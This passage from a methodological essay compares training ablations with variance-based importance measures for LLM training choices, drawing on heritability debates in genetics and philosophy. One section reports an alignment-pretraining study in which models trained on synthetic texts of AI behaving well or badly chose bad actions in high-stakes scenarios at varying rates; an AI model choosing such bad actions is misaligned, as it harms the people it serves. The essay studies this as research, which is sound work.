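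The same researchers also swapped the labels in a smaller version of Olmo 3's preference dataset, so that the model learned to prefer the replies originally marked as worse. Values associated with refusal rose, and the overall changes were larger than with the original labels, even though both runs used the same pairs of replies. The researchers suggest that it was easier to make the already fine-tuned model safer than to undo what it had learned. Both here and in Guo and colleagues' experiment, data that agreed with the model's earlier training changed it more than data that opposed it. An ablation of a late stage therefore partly measures what the model learned in earlier stages.

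### Removing one choice or adding one

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes two common ways to test several components. A leave-one-out design removes each component in turn from the full system. An add-one-in design starts from a simple baseline and adds the components one after another.

The measured effect of a training choice can depend on which other choices are already in the recipe. In the modified example, the refusal rate is *b* with neither the filter nor dataset A, and *b* + 28 with both. If the filter is added first, it raises the rate by 20 points and dataset A then adds 8. If dataset A is added first, it raises the rate by 28 points and the filter then adds nothing. The leave-one-out effects are zero for the filter and 8 points for dataset A, so they sum to 8 rather than 28. The filter's leave-one-out effect of zero means only that the developer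 can drop the filter without changing the refusal rate if dataset A is kept.

Similar disagreements occur in real systems. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) tests the parts of Rainbow, a reinforcement-learning agent that adds several improvements to an older algorithm, DQN. One improvement has the agent predict the whole distribution of future rewards rather than their average. Adding only this improvement to DQN made it worse on some small tasks, and Rainbow did better without it on some tasks.

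For large models, the compute required often determines how an ablation is designed. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) first tests each change on top of a baseline, in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 processor-hours. It then combines the best changes and leaves them out one at a time, in runs of 16,000 processor-hours. This is a sensible compromise, although the shorter first round can miss a change that helps only in combination with others.

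In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide enough runs to compare both designs on a behaviour score. They tested whether models behave worse because their training data contains so much text about badly behaved AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using a filter that removed most discussion of AI and affected about 9% of the pretraining data. They replaced the removed text by resampling the remaining documents. In other runs, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of such situations. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before and after identical post-training.

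| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| Unfiltered, with good examples | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Filtered, with good examples | 4.2 | 15.6 |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples | 50.8 | 26.9 |

In the base models, adding the filter to the plain recipe lowers the rate of bad choices by 13.8 points, while removing it from the recipe with good examples raises the rate by only 5.0. Adding the good examples to the plain recipe lowers the rate by 35.5 points, and removing them from the recipe with the filter raises it by 26.7. Either way, the good examples matter more than the filter. The filter's effect is smaller in percentage points when good examples are present, but larger in relative terms, since it removes 31% of the bad choices without the examples and 54% with them.

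The synthetic documents described situations like those in the questions, which might have made the good examples look more effective than they are. Tice and colleagues therefore held out a second set of questions with no matching documents. On this set, the good examples reduced bad choices from 40% to 6%, and the filter reduced them to 22%. The bad examples had raised the rate by about 6 points on the first set but made no difference on the second.

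After post-training, the filter's effect on the plain recipe shrank to 4.1 points, and with good examples the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. The bad examples had made the base model worse, but after post-training the model trained on them did 8 points better than the plain recipe. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

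Each recipe was run only once, at a cost of about $35,000, and the published error bars cover variation in question wording but not between seeds. The effect of the good examples is much too large to be seed noise of the size found in other experiments. The filter's effects after post-training could be noise of that size, so even their direction is uncertain.

### Switching off parts of a finished model

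Researchers who study the internal workings of models use "ablation" for a different operation. They disable one component of a trained model and measure how much worse the model performs. The component might be an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another. This requires no retraining, so they can test thousands of components with less compute than one training run.

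A component ablation shows what the finished model uses. If a model stops refusing harmful requests when a particular attention head is disabled, its refusals depend on that head. The result doesn't show whether the head learned this role from the preference dataset, the supervised examples or the pretraining text. A model trained without the preference dataset might refuse just as often using other heads. In a retraining ablation, the whole network can adapt to the change, whereas in a component ablation the remaining weights were trained with the missing part present and stay fixed.

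Researchers also disagree about which value should replace the component's output, since later parts of the network still need an input. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the usual options: zero, the component's average output, its output on a random other prompt, and its output on a matched prompt that lacks the relevant information. They argue that only the damage from deleting information the model needs reflects the component's importance, and that a bad replacement can do further damage by "spoofing" the model with false or contradictory information.

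Their solution, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that harms the model least. They tested it on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much harm as substituting zero, 33% as much as substituting the average output and 18% as much as substituting the output on a random prompt. By this standard, substituting zero would have overestimated a typical component's importance about ninefold here. Matched prompts gave results much closer to optimal ablation, but researchers have to construct them for each task, and some tasks may have no suitable match.

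Ablating training data can cause a problem similar to spoofing. When Yao and colleagues reversed the datives, they removed the normal evidence and also taught the model an opposite pattern. Li and Janson's solution, to use the replacement that changes the model least, is reasonable for a component that nobody intends to replace. It is less useful for training data, because a developer deciding whether to keep a dataset usually has a particular alternative in mind. That alternative is the right reference value, even if it teaches the model something new.

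## When do the two measures agree, and when do they diverge?

An ablation compares two runs, and the variance across a population of runs can also be expressed as an average over pairs. If two runs are picked at random from the population, the expected squared difference between their scores is twice the variance. This makes it possible to write a share of the variance in terms of ablation effects, and to work out when the two measures should rank training choices in the same order.

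### From ablation effects to shares

Researchers can calculate the total share from pairs of runs that are identical, even in their seed, except that one run has a fresh random draw of choice *i* from the population. If the training choices are independent, the old and new values are two independent draws under identical conditions. Half the expected squared difference between the two scores, *Y* and *Y*′, is then the variance that choice *i* produces under those conditions. Averaging over all runs gives

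½ E[(*Y* − *Y*′)²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ)] = *T*ᵢ Var(*Y*).

The difference *Y* − *Y*′ is an ablation effect for a single seed, with a random reference value. A choice's total share times the variance therefore equals half its mean squared ablation effect. Gao and Zhao credit this formula to a 1999 paper by Jansen. The software package described in *sensobol* (2021) uses the formula by default to estimate total shares.

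A researcher who also changes the seed between the two runs gets a larger number, because it includes the seed's variance. They can estimate that variance from repeated runs of one recipe and subtract it, but the result leaves out any interaction between the choice and the seed.

The formula needs no statistical model of how the choices affect the score. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to study choices in data analysis, such as whether to drop incomplete records or fill in the missing values. The method groups analyses that differ in only one decision, measures the spread of results in each group, and summarises the spreads. Taking the variance as the measure of spread and the mean as the summary gives the total share. A common alternative is to fit a model that predicts the results from the decisions, as van Rijn and Hutter did with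 a random forest, but Rewolinski and colleagues found that such models often fit poorly.

For a choice with two values, the formula becomes simpler. Let *p* be the fraction of runs with one of the values and *a* the effect of switching to it. A random draw changes the value in 2*p*(1 − *p*) of cases, and half the mean squared effect is *p*(1 − *p*)*a*², the contribution used earlier for the filter and the dataset. If the effect depends on the rest of the recipe or on the seed, *a* varies from run to run, and the two shares treat this variation differently:

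*S*ᵢ Var(*Y*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(E[*a*])²

*T*ᵢ Var(*Y*) = *p*(1 − *p*)E[*a*²].

The variance share squares the average effect, while the total share averages the squared effects. They are equal only if the effect is the same in every run. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives the general rule that, for choices with any number of values, the two shares are equal if and only if the score is the sum of a part that depends only on choice *i* and a part that depends only on everything else.

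Actual ablations seldom use a random reference value. A developer who wants to know what a filter does will usually compare it with no filter, however rare unfiltered runs are. If *Y*ᵣ is the score with a fixed reference value *r*, and *m* is the score averaged over the values of choice *i* with everything else held constant, then

E[(*Y* − *Y*ᵣ)²] = *T*ᵢ Var(*Y*) + E[(*m* − *Y*ᵣ)²].

The last term measures how far the reference value is from the typical value. In the original imaginary population, removing the filter wherever it occurs changes the score by 20 points in 98% of runs, so the mean squared effect is 392. The filter's variance contributes 7.84 of this, and the remaining 384.16 comes from comparing every run with an unusual recipe.

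### When the rankings match

With two-valued choices, both measures give the same ranking if the effects are additive, the choices are independent, and every choice divides the runs in the same proportion. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is then the same for every choice, so a choice with a larger effect also has a larger share of the variance.

If a choice has more than two values, the two measures agree reliably only if the reference value is also typical of the population. Suppose five preference datasets are equally common and raise the refusal rate by 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 points, while a learning-rate setting, which divides the runs evenly, changes it by 9. The dataset contributes a variance of 18 and the learning rate 20.25, so the learning rate ranks first. An ablation that replaces the strongest dataset with the weakest has an effect of 12 points, so the dataset ranks first. With random replacements,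 the root mean squared effects are 6.0 points for the dataset and 6.4 for the learning rate, which is the same ranking as the variances give.

Even when the two measures rank influences in the same order, they give different ratios between them, because variance depends on the square of the effect. An effect two and a half times as large as another has more than six times the variance. A developer who reads variance shares of 80% and 13% as effect sizes will think the smaller effect is hardly worth attention, when it is 40% as large as the other.

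### How common each value is

In the original imaginary population, the filter ranks first by ablation and the dataset ranks first by variance share. The rankings differ only because 98% of the runs use the filter. Changing this percentage changes all the variance shares, but the ablation effects stay at 20 points for the filter and 8 for the dataset.

| Runs with the filter | Total variance | Filter | Preference dataset | Seed |
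| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 125 | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| 98% | 32.84 | 24% | 49% | 27% |
| 100% | 25 | 0% | 64% | 36% |

The filter accounts for a larger share of the variance than the dataset whenever between about 4% and 96% of runs use the filter. The dataset's variance is 16 in every row of the table, but its share rises from 13% in the top row to 64% in the bottom row because the total variance shrinks.

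If the frequency is known, a share can easily be converted back into an effect. In the middle row, the filter's 24% is a variance of 7.84, and dividing that by 0.98 × 0.02 gives 400, the square of the filter's effect of 20. In the last row, the effect can't be recovered this way because the calculation would divide zero by zero.

Near the extremes, small errors in the frequency change the share a lot. The filter's share would be 32% if 97% of runs used it and 14% if 99% did. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) studies this kind of error by measuring how much the total share changes when the distribution of the inputs does. Anyone who estimates shares for the models companies train would need such a check, since nobody knows exactly how common each training choice is.

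A variance share can also be read as the effect of an intervention. According to *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, heritability in the standard genetic model reflects the causal effect of eliminating the genetic differences in a population. If every run in the original imaginary population used dataset A, the variance would fall from 32.84 to 16.84, a drop of 49%, the dataset's share. This intervention changes many runs and narrows the spread of their scores, whereas an ablation changes one recipe and gives a different score. A regulator who wanted models from different companies to behave more alike might care about the spread, but a developer deciding whether to keep a dataset needs the ablation result.

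### When the effect depends on the recipe

When factors interact, the effect on variance of giving every run the same value of one factor depends on which value they receive. In the modified example, where dataset A makes up for a missing filter, the total variance is 30.56. Giving every run the filter would lower it to 25, but removing the filter from every run would raise it to 205, because the datasets would then always differ by 28 points. The filter's 6% share of the variance is the average reduction across the two settings, weighted by how common each one is.

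Interactions can also make the size of an ablation effect misleading. Suppose two training choices are each on in half the runs, independently of each other, and chance plays no role. The score rises by 40 points when the combination of choices satisfies a certain rule. The table compares three possible rules.

| Condition for the 40-point rise | Variance share of each choice | Share of the interaction | Total share of each choice | Effect of removing one choice from the full recipe | Effect of adding one choice to the empty recipe |
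| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both choices on | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 40 points lower | 40 points × 0 = none |
| At least one on | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | None | 40 points higher |
| Exactly one on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 points higher | 40 points higher |

If the rise requires both choices, removing either one eliminates all of it, so the two ablation effects add up to 80 points even though the rise is only 40. If either choice is enough, removing one from the full recipe has no effect, and a developer who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. They would find the 40-point effect only by removing both. The variance shares are identical in both cases, so a developer can't use them to determine which one applies.

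This tie depends on the even split. If each choice is on in 90% of runs, the interaction accounts for 5% of the variance when the rise requires both choices, and for 82% when either is enough. In the second case, only the 1% of runs with neither choice score differently from the rest. Most runs have both choices on, so changing one usually makes no difference.

Under the exactly-one rule, the variance shares are zero, as in the earlier example of two stages whose prompt formats must match. Changing either choice always moves the score by the full 40 points, up in half the runs and down in the other half.

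Even the total share can hide a choice that matters a great deal in a few recipes. Suppose two choices are each on in half the runs. The first changes the score by 40 points in 2% of recipes and does nothing in the others, while the second always changes it by 6 points. Their contributions to the total shares are 8 and 9, so the second ranks slightly higher. For a safety-relevant behaviour, a developer might reasonably worry more about the first. Rewolinski and colleagues let the analyst replace the mean with the maximum for such cases, and they construct an example in which a decision is harmless on average but causes severe problems in rare configurations. With the maximum, the two choices above score 40 and 6, so the first ranks higher. But the maximum depends on a few extreme comparisons, which could be seed noise if each recipe has only one run.

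How much interactions matter depends on the field. Hill and colleagues found that most genetic variance looks additive. But Saltelli and co-authors, cited by Rewolinski and colleagues, studied a project in which many research teams analysed the same data, and found that most of the variation in results came from interactions between the teams' decisions. Decisions in data analysis seem closer to training choices than genes do, because people make a small number of them and each can change the effects of later ones. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason not to assume that training choices act additively.

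### Correlated choices

In the earlier example, even a weak correlation between the filter and the dataset raised the sum of the variance shares to about 110%. In the extreme case, half the runs have both the filter and dataset A, and the other half have neither. With additive effects of 20 and 8 points, the two groups differ by 28 points, and the total variance is 205, including 9 from the seed.

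Both choices now have a variance share of 96%, because sorting the runs by either one produces the same two groups. Both also have a total share of zero, because a run's dataset determines whether it had the filter, and vice versa. Each choice therefore looks almost all-important by its variance share and irrelevant by its total share, while the ablation effects are still 20 and 8 points.

The link between ablation and variance still holds if the researcher draws the new value independently of the rest of the recipe. Half the mean squared ablation effect is then 100 for the filter and 16 for the dataset, the same as if the choices were independent. Adding 9 for the seed gives 125, which is 80 less than the total variance. The difference arises because the two choices raise or lower the score together, and there is no obvious way to assign it to either.

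*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) addresses this problem by calculating two versions of each share, one that includes influence through correlated inputs and one that excludes it. The resulting four numbers per input are less misleading than a single number, but harder to turn into a ranking.

Permutation importance, a popular measure for prediction models, mixes several of these quantities. The analyst shuffles the values of one input across cases and measures how much the predictions worsen. *MDA for random forests* (2021) shows that when inputs are correlated, the result is the sum of three terms: the ordinary total share, a total share calculated as if the input were independent of the others, and a third term with no such simple interpretation.

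Shuffling also creates combinations that never occurred. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that with strongly correlated inputs the prediction model has to extrapolate. In the example above, a model fitted to the runs would have to extrapolate the refusal rate for a filtered run with dataset B, and it would fit equally well with the whole 28 points assigned to the filter or to the dataset. A developer can train that combination and measure the rate, which is the clearest advantage of ablation over an analysis of existing runs.

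### Reference values nobody has used

An ablation can use a reference value that is absent from the population, and the variance shares contain no information about that value's effect. Suppose a developer in the original imaginary population considers a new preference dataset, C, whose refusal rate is 30 points below dataset B's. Replacing dataset A with C lowers the rate by 38 points, so the dataset ranks above the filter by ablation. The dataset's variance is still 16, because no run in the population uses C. Yao and colleagues' study of word order also used a reference value absent from the population, sentences reversed to put the longer phrase first, which no natural English text does consistently. These sentences produced by far the largest ablation effect.

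*Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) describes a method from sensitivity analysis, the anchored decomposition, which holds the other inputs at one fixed point, the anchor, instead of averaging over them. The effect of an input is the change in the result when only that input moves away from the anchor. An add-one-in ablation does this with the baseline recipe as the anchor. In the modified example, starting from no filter and dataset B, the filter's effect is 20 points, the dataset's is 28, and the interaction is −20, which add up to the 28-point difference between the full recipe and the baseline.

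The anchor determines how closely the results resemble those from averaging over a population. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two decompositions coincide if the inputs are independent, the function is linear in each input when the others are fixed, and the anchor is the mean of the inputs. *ANOVA Gaussian process modeling for high-dimensional stochastic computational models* (2019) also recommends the mean as the anchor for simulations.

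Using the mean as the baseline works for a temperature or a pressure but not for most training choices. Any score that depends only on two-valued choices meets the linearity condition, but the mean value of the filter is 0.98, and a training run either uses the filter or doesn't. Applying the filter to 98% of the documents would be a different choice with its own effect. The nearest practical substitute is to use the most common recipe as the baseline, which at least keeps the comparison close to what developers do.

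### The direction of an effect

Variance shares are computed from squares, so they are never negative when choices are independent, and they don't show the direction of an effect. Suppose one dataset raises the refusal rate by 8 points and another lowers it by 8, both relative to the same alternative. If the two datasets are equally common across runs, they contribute the same variance. This is a minor problem when effects are additive, because the group means show the direction.

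When the direction of an effect depends on the recipe, the group means can also hide it. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the examples of badly behaved AI raised the rate of bad choices by 6.1 points before post-training and lowered it by 8.0 points after it. In a population where half the models had post-training and half had the bad examples, the examples would lower the rate by about 1 point on average. They would contribute 0.2 to the variance through this average effect, and 12.7 if their interaction with post-training is included. The experiment had only one run per recipe, so the reversal may be partly due to chance. If it is real, a developer needs to know both ablation effects, because neither the average effect nor the total share of variance shows that the examples are harmful before post-training and helpful after it.

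### Counterfactual heritability

Geneticists face the same difficulty when they try to give heritability a causal meaning. Lei, Shi, Cao and Zhao (2026), in a paper also titled *Heritability* but unrelated to the essay about arms, define it through an imaginary ablation. They compare a person with a hypothetical twin who has a different random draw of genes but lives in exactly the same environment. With *Y*(*G*) for the person's trait and *Y*(*G*′) for the twin's, *counterfactual heritability* is

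*ξ* = Var(*Y*(*G*) − *Y*(*G*′)) / (2 Var(*Y*(*G*))) = 1 − Cor(*Y*(*G*), *Y*(*G*′)).

If genes and environment are independent, this is the genes' total share of the variance. It includes gene-environment interactions, which ordinary heritability leaves out. "Environment" also covers chance events in a person's development, so its counterpart in training includes the random seed.

Counterfactual heritability can be positive when ordinary heritability is zero. In one of Lei and colleagues' examples, a gene *g* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the trait is *βgE*₂ + *E*₁. The environmental factors *E*₁ and *E*₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance ¼. People with and without the gene have the same average trait, so ordinary heritability is zero. But the gene raises the trait for people with a positive *E*₂ and lowers it for those with a negative one, so counterfactual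 heritability *ξ* is *β*²/(4 + 2*β*²), which is one third when *β* = 2.

A dataset could affect training in the same way, raising the refusal rate with some seeds and lowering it with others. Its variance share and its seed-averaged ablation effect would both be zero. A developer choosing a recipe for future runs wants the average, because the seeds of those runs are unknown. But the average could badly mislead someone trying to explain why one particular model refuses so often.

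*ξ* is difficult to measure because nobody can observe the same person with two sets of genes. Data can show how the trait varies among people with each gene, but not how the trait would differ in the same person with a different gene. Gao and Zhao constructed a pair of models that shows why this matters, with the numbers rescaled here to refusal rates. With some training choice, half the seeds give a refusal rate of 40% and half give 20%. Without it, half give 20% and half give 0%.

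| | With the choice | Without it | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility 1, half the seeds | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Possibility 1, other half | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| Possibility 2, half the seeds | 40% | 0% | 40 points |
| Possibility 2, other half | 20% | 20% | None |

If half the runs include the choice, its variance share is 50% and its average ablation effect is 20 points in both cases, but its total share is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second. Separate runs with and without the choice would give the same scores in both cases. Running the same seed with and without the choice could distinguish the two cases, provided the seed still reproduces the same luck after the choice changes.

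Without such pairs, a researcher can only calculate bounds on *ξ*. Lei and colleagues show that *ξ* is smallest when the cases rank in the same order under both values. For a choice with two values, it is largest when the order is reversed. In the example with *β* = 2, the bounds are 13% and 87%, and the true value is 33%. Measuring *E*₂, the environmental factor that interacts with the gene, narrows the range by raising the lower bound to the true value.

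The gap between the measures is especially large for traits that someone either has or lacks. Lei and colleagues calculate an ordinary heritability of 0.30 and a counterfactual heritability of 0.85 for one such trait, and 0.08 and 0.67 for another. A safety test that a model either passes or fails illustrates why. If a dataset raises the chance of passing from 45% to 55% and half the runs use it, its variance share is only 1%, because that share depends on the square of the 10-point difference in probability. Yet the dataset must change the result for at least 10% of seeds, so its total share is at least 10%. If it helps with some seeds and hurts with others, the total share could be as high as 100%. A variance share of 1% for a pass-or-fail behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a choice is unimportant.

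The definition must also specify where the twin's genes come from. Zhao distinguishes a twin with the same parents from an unrelated person. Siblings are more alike than unrelated people, so a twin with the same parents gives a smaller number, exactly half Falconer's estimate in the simplest model. For training runs, a researcher must similarly choose whether to draw a replacement dataset from those the same company might have used or from those used anywhere in the industry. The first seems more relevant to a company reviewing its own decisions, and the second to someone comparing companies.

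Gao and Zhao extend the measure to several causes that may influence one another, and call this *counterfactual explainability*. It requires a diagram of which causes affect which. For each cause, they resample only the part that earlier causes don't determine, and let later causes change in response. If a television presenter only repeats a weather model's forecast, the measure attributes all of the forecast's accuracy to the model, although the two forecasts are identical.

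In the example with two prompt formats, suppose one team chooses the format for supervised fine-tuning and another chooses the format for preference training, and a behaviour appears only if the formats match. If each team chooses by tossing a coin, each choice has an explainability of 100%. Now suppose the second team instead looks at the first team's format and tosses a coin to decide whether to copy it. The records would look the same, with all four combinations equally common. But changing the first team's choice would no longer affect the behaviour, because whether the second team matched it would still depend only on the coin. The first choice now has an explainability of zero, while the second still has 100%.

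An ablation that changes the first format while holding the second constant would still show a large effect in both cases. Whether that comparison is right depends on what the second team would have done with its format if the first had changed. The same question arises when a developer retunes the learning rate after changing a dataset. A researcher can't answer it from records of finished runs, and has to find out how the developers made their decisions.

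Gao and Zhao assume that outcomes keep the same order whichever value a cause takes, which lets them get a single number from data instead of a range. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in applications. For training runs, it would mean that a seed that gives a relatively high refusal rate with one dataset also gives a relatively high one with every other dataset. The assumption would hold if effects were additive, but then there would be none of the interactions that make counterfactual explainability differ from the ordinary variance share.

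## What did the dispute over heritability establish?

Geneticists and philosophers of biology have argued for about fifty years over whether dividing up the variance of a trait reveals its causes. The dispute grew out of research on intelligence. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen put the heritability of IQ scores at about 80% and concluded that differences in environment could not account for the gap in average scores between Black and white Americans. In his 1974 article, Lewontin objected to the method behind such claims. He argued that a trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change completely when the environment does, so people were wrong to read heritability as a measure of how little a change in the environment could achieve. Otherwise, he pointed out, nobody could treat inborn errors of metabolism, genetic diseases in which the body cannot process a particular substance.

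People with the disease phenylketonuria have inherited two faulty copies of a certain gene and cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of the protein in ordinary food. It builds up in the blood and damages the developing brain. Children who eat a diet low in phenylalanine from soon after birth mostly avoid the damage. In a population where everyone eats ordinary food, the gene accounts for almost all the variation in this kind of brain damage, so its heritability is close to 100%. In a population made up only of people with two faulty copies, some of whom had the diet as children, diet accounts for most of the variation and heritability is close to zero, even though the gene works the same way in both populations.

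### Norms of reaction

Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the *norm of reaction*, which lists the trait that each genotype (set of genes) produces in each environment. Plotting the trait against the environment gives one line for each genotype. He drew such a graph of survival from an experiment by Dobzhansky and Spassky, who raised fruit-fly larvae with different versions of one chromosome at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few versions led to poor survival at every temperature. Most of the others differed in how they responded to temperature, and many of the lines crossed, so the best version at one temperature was often not the best at another.

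An analysis of variance summarises these lines only over the conditions in which the population lives. Suppose two lines cross at a moderate temperature and most of the population lives in the cold. One genotype then does better almost everywhere the population lives, and the analysis attributes a lot of variance to genes and very little to interaction. Over the full range of temperatures, neither genotype has an advantage on average, and the interaction is large. Lewontin therefore called the analysis local. *Locality* here means that a variance share depends on the population and the range of conditions in which researchers measured it.

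He allowed one exception. If the effects of genes and environment are additive, the lines are parallel, and he held that the frequency of each genotype and environment then makes no difference. This is true of the effects themselves, but their shares of the variance still depend on frequency. In the original imaginary population of training runs, the effects are additive, yet the data filter's share falls from 80% to 24% when the fraction of runs that use it rises from 50% to 98%.

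Lewontin also warned that a study finding little interaction does not justify assuming additivity. Lines that cross elsewhere on the graph can look parallel over a short stretch, so a study of a narrow range of conditions tends to underestimate the interaction.

A norm of reaction for training would list the expected behaviour score of every recipe. An ablation effect is the difference between two entries in that list. A variance share summarises all the entries, weighted by how common each recipe is.

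### One plant and a field of plants

It is often impossible to say how much each cause contributed to a single outcome. Lewontin gave the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, their contributions can be measured by counting the bricks each man laid. But when one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick doesn't show who built more of the wall. Genes and environment are like the man mixing mortar and the man laying bricks, and so are pretraining and post-training. Nobody can say how many points of a model's refusal rate come from pretraining as a whole, because without pretraining there would be no sensible replies to score.

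The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished apportioning causal responsibility within one individual from apportioning it across a population, where it can make sense to say that one factor accounts for more of the variation than another. He concluded in 1988 that different sciences understand causal responsibility differently. A physicist can say how much of a particle's acceleration comes from gravity and how much from electricity, but a biologist cannot do the same for genes and environment in one plant.

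Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, argued that a single definition covers all these cases. His main example is an invented table of corn plant heights for three strains and three fertilisers.

| Strain | SuperGro | FastGro | Green | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expensive | 145 | 115 | 85 | 115 |
| Normal | 140 | 110 | 80 | 110 |
| Cheap | 135 | 105 | 75 | 105 |
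| Mean | 140 | 110 | 80 | 110 |

The sum of squares is 3 × (5² + 0² + 5²) = 150 for the strain and 3 × (30² + 0² + 30²) = 5,400 for the fertiliser. There is no interaction, so the fertiliser accounts for 97% of the variance and the strain for 3%. The fertiliser changes the height by up to 60 cm and the strain by up to 10 cm, a ratio of 6 to 1, which becomes 36 to 1 when squared.

Northcott defines the strength of a cause as the level of the effect with the cause, minus the level it would have had with some alternative under suitable background conditions. This is an ablation effect, with the alternative as the reference value. For example, a single plant of the Expensive strain grown with SuperGro is 145 cm tall. With no genes it would not have grown, so its genes are responsible for 145 cm. Its height would also have been zero in an environment where nothing can grow (Northcott suggests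 interstellar space), so the environment is responsible for 145 cm too. The two figures don't have to add up to the plant's height, because removing both causes together also reduces the height by only 145 cm.

The same formula gives unequal results when the alternatives are less drastic. SuperGro adds 45 cm to this plant compared with the average of the other two fertilisers, while the Expensive strain adds 7.5 cm compared with the average of the other two strains. Northcott concludes that Sober's two kinds of question differ only in the reference value.

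Sober had illustrated the difficulty with a story in which Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead while Watson stands ready to shoot if Holmes doesn't. Moriarty would have died even without Holmes's shot. In Northcott's analysis, the shot has its full effect compared with nobody shooting, and no effect compared with Watson shooting. Similarly, suppose a developer is considering dropping a data filter, and the team responsible for preference data would respond by adding more examples of refusals. Whether the filter matters depends on whether the comparison includes that response.

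### The best purchase

Northcott then considers a farmer who grows equal numbers of all nine combinations and can afford one improvement. Suppose she can raise the proportion of the Expensive strain from a third to two thirds, which adds 2.5 cm to the average height, or raise the proportion of SuperGro from a third to a half, which adds 7.5 cm. She should buy fertiliser, as the analysis of variance suggests. But if the choice is between planting only the Expensive strain, which adds 5 cm, and raising the proportion of SuperGro to 40%, which adds 3 cm, she should buy seed. The sums of squares are 150 for strain and 5,400 for fertiliser in both cases, because they are calculated from the plants she already has and not from the changes she could make.

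Variance shares fare even worse in an example with an interaction. A farmer has an old greenhouse and an old strain, and can replace one of them.

| Yield per plant | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old strain | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| New strain | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Mean | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The new strain would raise the yield from 4 to 8 and the new greenhouse would raise it from 4 to 6, so the farmer should buy the strain. Yet the strain's share of the variance is zero, because both strains have the same mean yield, while the greenhouse's share is 20%. Total shares, which Northcott doesn't discuss, also favour the greenhouse, by 100% to 80%, because the greenhouse makes a large difference to plants of the new strain. Both calculations include the yield of 2 from growing the new strain in the new greenhouse, although the farmer can't afford to buy both.

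In practice, hardly anyone would decide to buy a greenhouse based only on a sum of squares. Northcott agrees but replies that if biologists must use common sense to correct the results, they are already relying on some other idea of causal importance. In another article, Northcott blames the mistake on an "unwitting inheritance of bad philosophy".

His argument holds for decisions, including a developer's decision about which part of a recipe to change, but it doesn't show that variance shares are useless for describing a population. An explanation of why the corn plants in the field differ in height should include the fertiliser, regardless of what the farmer should buy next.

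### Causes that actually vary

Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, defended singling out the causes that vary. He was addressing a puzzle from John Stuart Mill, that every effect has many necessary causes, so it is not obvious what, apart from our interests, justifies calling one the cause and the others background conditions. Critics of gene-centred biology had argued that nothing does, because the rest of the cell is as necessary for a trait as the genes are. Waters answered that the *actual difference makers*, the factors that vary in a population and account for its differences, have a special status.

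Ward's full definition, in *Explaining Individual Differences* (2023), has four requirements. The factor must be a cause of the trait, the trait must vary in the population, the causal relationship must hold under at least some of the conditions that occur there, and variation in the factor must account for part of the variation in the trait. A factor meets the last requirement if giving one member of the population another member's value of the factor would change the first member's trait. For skin damage, lifetime exposure to the sun meets this requirement, but the sun's total output of ultraviolet light does not, because it is the same for everyone.

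This swap closely resembles the random redraw used to calculate a total share. If training choices are independent, a choice's total share is above zero if it passes the swap test and zero if it fails. The definition therefore identifies which choices contribute to differences between runs, but does not rank them. The data filter and the preference dataset both pass in the original imaginary population.

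Northcott objects to Waters that whoever picks the population has already settled which causes can vary. But *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?* accepts that, once someone has specified the population, it is a matter of fact which factors make the difference in it. A list of difference makers across training runs can therefore be objective, as long as it comes with a description of the population.

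Philosophers have proposed other grounds for singling out a cause. According to *Causal selection in context* (2025), some favour causes whose relationship to the effect is specific, stable or proportionate. Stability would be a useful criterion for training choices, because a developer can rely more on a moderate effect that recurs across many recipes than on a larger one that depends on one recipe.

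### Uniform causes of variation

Ward argues that factors which don't vary can also help explain variation. Her example is the photograph of a striped dress that became famous in 2015 because some people saw it as blue and black and others as white and gold. The colours in the photograph lie mostly along the range from blue to yellow, like those of natural daylight. Everyone looked at the same photograph, so its colours were not an actual difference maker. But when Gegenfurtner and colleagues shifted the colours towards pink and green, the disagreement practically disappeared.

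She therefore defines a *cause of variation* as anything that someone could, in principle, change to reduce the trait's variance while the distribution of the other relevant factors stays the same. Changes that only increase the variance don't count, because the aim is to explain why the trait varies instead of being uniform.

The modified example, in which preference dataset A makes up for a missing filter, shows how this applies to training. The variance across runs is 205 if none of them use the filter and 25 if they all do. When no run uses the filter, its share of the variance is zero, but by Ward's definition its absence is a cause of most of the variation. Likewise, a learning rate shared by every run might make them all more sensitive to the seed.

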